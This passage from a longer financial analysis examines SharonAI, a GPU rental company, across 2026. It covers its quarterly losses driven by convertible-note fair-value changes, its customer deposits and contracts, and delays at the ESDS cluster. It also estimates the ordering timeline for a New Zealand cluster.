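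Customers had contracted for 120 MW, including the 72 MW backed by Nvidia. That left 92 MW, more than 40% of SharonAI's secured capacity, without a customer, up from 16 MW in mid-July. Yet Manning told analysts that the company was "not going to go YOLO capacity", meaning it would not recklessly take on space before it had customers and financing. At his figure of $39 million per megawatt, equipping the 92 MW would cost about $3.6 billion, nearly twice the cash SharonAI held at the end of June.

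The risk depends on when SharonAI has to start paying rent, which it has not disclosed. Much of the space it called "secured" at the end of 2025 had no agreed start date yet.

### The second-quarter loss

Sharon AI (2026) published its second-quarter results on 6 August. Revenue was $1.9 million, more than five times that of a year earlier but tiny compared with the $7.1 billion of contracts it held at the end of June. None of the large contracts had started, and SharonAI had promised the first big clusters for the third quarter.

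The net loss was $430.4 million, of which $400.4 million came from a change in the value of SharonAI's convertible notes. Suppose a lender pays $100 for a note that it can exchange for two shares. At $40 a share, the note is worth more than the shares, which would fetch only $80. If the share price rises to $80, the two shares are worth $160, so the note is worth at least that much. SharonAI carries its notes at fair value, so it would have to book a loss of about $60.

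The loss arose because SharonAI's share price had risen sharply. It reflects a real cost to existing shareholders, because the lenders can get $160 of shares for $100. If the share price falls, SharonAI will book a gain on any notes it still carries this way. Both the loss and any such gain are poor measures of how well the company rents out GPUs.

Without the change in the notes, the loss was about $30 million, including more than $14 million of unrealized currency losses. SharonAI also reported adjusted EBITDA of $0.6 million. This measure of profit excludes interest, tax, depreciation and various items that management regards as unusual. Bacudo noted that it was up from a loss of $1.7 million a year earlier.

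The improvement in adjusted EBITDA came from a $6.5 million gain on shares rather than from computing. The shares are in New Era, the company that bought SharonAI's half of the Texas venture. Without that gain, adjusted EBITDA would have been a loss of $5.9 million. The GPU business earned a gross profit of $1.2 million, but selling and administrative costs were $8.7 million.

SharonAI's balance sheet at the end of June showed $1.9 billion in cash and $303 million in prepayments for equipment, software and leases. The company also held $144 million of customer deposits, which it counted in its operating cash flow for the half-year. Most of the deposits therefore seem to have gone directly to SharonAI, rather than being held in escrow until customers accepted their clusters. If the New Zealand laboratory paid a deposit in the same way, SharonAI could use it to buy GPUs.

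At the same time, Anuj Goel, formerly of the Australian bank Macquarie, replaced Tim Broadfoot as SharonAI's finance chief. A single type of financial instrument can outweigh everything else in the accounts he takes over, and SharonAI had already disclosed weak controls over its accounting for such instruments.

### The first accepted cluster

Manning also told analysts on 6 August that SharonAI had handed over a B300 cluster to a customer that month. SharonAI later announced that the global technology company had accepted the first cluster under its $950 million contract, which was probably the same cluster.

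SharonAI had announced that contract on 14 May and delivered the first cluster about three months later, on schedule. This was the first sign that the company could deliver on one of its large contracts.

The start of service for ESDS looked less certain. On the August call, a B. Riley Securities analyst noted that it was due on 16 September and asked Manning to confirm the date or say what could go wrong. Manning did not confirm it. According to SharonAI's transcript, he said he had visited the site the week before and the data centers looked "in good order", but the company still had to get the computers delivered, running and handed over.

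SharonAI also gave inconsistent revenue guidance that day. In its written results, the company expected revenue to "ramp materially from the third quarter", but Manning said on the call that the first material revenue would come in the fourth, which proved more realistic.

### September and October: software and sites

In September SharonAI signed a five-year agreement with Rafay Systems for orchestration software, which assigns GPUs to customers and lets staff run many clusters from one place. The agreement could cover up to 150,000 GPUs, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Sharon AI signs five-year Rafay deal for GPU orchestration*. That is more than twice the 64,000 that SharonAI plans to install by mid-2027. The software should be able to manage 150,000 GPUs, but SharonAI has not ordered that many.

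The software should be useful in New Zealand, where SharonAI will run its first site outside Australia. Without a common system, its engineers would have to manage that cluster separately from those in Australia. But the software won't prevent late hardware or an unfinished building, which Manning had named as the main risks to the schedule.

Sean reports that SharonAI also completed a SOC 2 Type II report in the third quarter. For such a report, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Large customers often ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data. SharonAI's sites now include a 15 MW hall in Western Sydney.

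In August, Manning said lenders had finished their technical checks and that SharonAI was close to announcing new debt. The $356 million GPU-backed loan followed in October.

### Third-quarter results

SharonAI's third-quarter revenue was $9.9 million and its net loss $43.8 million, according to Sean, who drew on the company's filings.

| | Reported in August | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|
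| Quarterly revenue | $1.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Quarterly net loss | $430.4 million | $43.8 million |
| Total contract value | About $8.8 billion | About $9.6 billion |
| Contracted capacity | 120 MW | 129 MW |
| Customer deposits | $144 million | About $0.8 billion |

The rise in deposits is the most encouraging change, because a customer that has put up money is much more likely to go through with a contract than one that has only signed it. But the two figures may not be strictly comparable, since much of the $0.8 billion is in escrow and most of June's deposits apparently were not.

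SharonAI also priced its new business well. It added about $0.8 billion of contracts and 9 MW between August and November. If those contracts run for five years, they bring in about $18 million per megawatt a year, close to the $19 million estimated for New Zealand. The contract total still included Nvidia's $4.88 billion at the guaranteed minimum, so it does not show whether SharonAI had found customers willing to pay more for that capacity.

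Revenue rose fivefold in a quarter but was still very small for a company with this much equipment. On 30 September SharonAI had $1.39 billion of construction in progress (assets it had paid for or received but not yet put into service) and only $89 million of technology equipment in service.

At $39 million per megawatt, $1.39 billion would pay for about 36 MW. SharonAI expects to bill for 30 MW from January 2027, the same amount that customers other than Nvidia had contracted for by the end of June. Most of the spending so far therefore probably went to Australian clusters for those earlier customers. That would leave little for New Zealand, although SharonAI may have ordered GPUs for the laboratory without paying much for them yet.

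SharonAI's annualized revenue was $50 million in September, and its target for January is $400 million to $450 million. ESDS, the technology company, Canva and GMI Cloud should together pay about $450 million a year once all their clusters are working, so the January target seems to depend on the contracts from the first half of 2026 and to include no revenue from New Zealand.

The September figure also suggests how much SharonAI had delivered to the technology company. SharonAI's older business was bringing in about $8 million a year in the second quarter. Even if all the growth since then came from the cluster that the technology company accepted in August, that cluster would earn about $42 million a year, or 22% of the annual revenue expected from the full contract. SharonAI had delivered the first stage on time, but most of the work was still to come.

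Sean argues that customer sign-off is holding SharonAI back. The chips have been bought, and SharonAI says the power is on at all 12 sites where it has contracted customers, but two large clusters still have to pass acceptance in December and January. The pending acceptance explains why the company isn't billing, but it doesn't show that the customers are slow, because a cluster also can't pass until the supplier has finished it. So much equipment was still out of service at the end of September that late delivery or installation is at least as likely a cause.

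### Promised and actual dates

In May Manning still expected revenue from ESDS to begin in September, MarketBeat reported. SharonAI's forecasts compare with the outcome as follows:

| Commitment | Original date or target | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| $950 million contract, first stage | Revenue by the end of September | First cluster accepted in August |
| $950 million contract, second stage | Revenue by the end of December | No completion announced |
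| ESDS | Delivery by 16 September | Full cluster not billing by the end of September |
| Company-wide revenue | At least $470 million a year by the end of 2026 | Target of $400 million to $450 million a year in January |
| Nvidia program | Installation in the first half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| New Zealand | Revenue from the first and second quarters of 2027 | Not yet due |

The quarterly revenue is enough to show that ESDS started late. If the whole ESDS cluster had begun billing on 16 September, it would have earned about $10 million by the end of the month:

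$250 million × 15 days ÷ 365 days = $10.3 million

SharonAI's total revenue for the quarter was less than that. ESDS may have been paying for part of its cluster, but SharonAI's revenue from all customers was running at $50 million a year in September, a fifth of what ESDS alone owes each year under the full contract.

ESDS's cluster is very probably one of the two due for acceptance in December and January, because SharonAI could hardly reach its January target without it. If so, ESDS will start paying in full about three or four months late. Late equipment is the simpler explanation for the delay. Bleecker Street had doubted that ESDS could pay or provide its letters of credit, and such problems could also delay a start, but there is no public evidence that they did.

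The company-wide revenue target slipped less. SharonAI moved it from the end of December to January and lowered it by $20 million to $70 million a year. SharonAI can still miss the new target if either customer finds a fault in December or January, because billing for the cluster would have to wait until SharonAI fixed the fault and the customer retested the cluster.

SharonAI's delays in 2026 are a better guide to its likely performance in New Zealand than its earlier record, which is worse. Its Melbourne "Supercluster" was still nearly empty at the end of 2025, but the company had very little money for most of that year.

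If the ESDS cluster passes in December or January, ESDS will have taken about eight to ten months to get from the 1 April announcement to full billing. Over the same period from 16 July, the New Zealand cluster would be earning money between mid-March and mid-May 2027. That is within SharonAI's announced range, so the New Zealand schedule already allows for a delay like the one at ESDS.

Still, the New Zealand project could easily take longer, because SharonAI knew NEXTDC's buildings before it began work for ESDS but is new to this site. It will also be working on the Nvidia program, which it wants billing in full by the third quarter of 2027. If the New Zealand project is delayed as much as the ESDS project was, the first part of the cluster would start bringing in revenue in the second or third quarter, and the last part might not do so until October. The first payments seem more likely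 to come in the second quarter than in the first.

### New Zealand in early December

SharonAI does not appear to have announced anything further about the New Zealand site by early December 2026. The customer, data center operator and location were still unnamed, and there was no public report of GPUs arriving. SharonAI had not publicly changed the timetable that Mitchell reported in July.

SharonAI's remark about power may be a small sign of progress. If the power is on at every site with a contracted customer, it is on at the New Zealand site, because the laboratory is a contracted customer. This would be unsurprising in an existing data center, and it doesn't show that the building has the liquid cooling or extra air cooling that the cluster is likely to need.

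Sean also describes SharonAI as renting out GPUs from halls in both countries, but this seems to be a general description of the business. It is weak evidence that a New Zealand cluster was already working, since the laboratory's payments were not due to start until 2027.

The lack of news is not yet a sign of delay. Counting back from the end of each quarter, with Manning's 12 to 14 weeks for delivery and two to four for installation, gives the latest dates for ordering:

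| Part of the cluster | Revenue starts no later than | GPUs ordered no later than |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 March 2027 | 25 November to 23 December 2026 |
| Last | 30 June 2027 | 24 February to 24 March 2027 |

These dates leave no time for the laboratory to test the cluster, so SharonAI would need to order somewhat earlier. To start earning revenue in the first quarter, it should have ordered the first GPUs by early December or be about to order them. SharonAI has not said whether it has placed that order.
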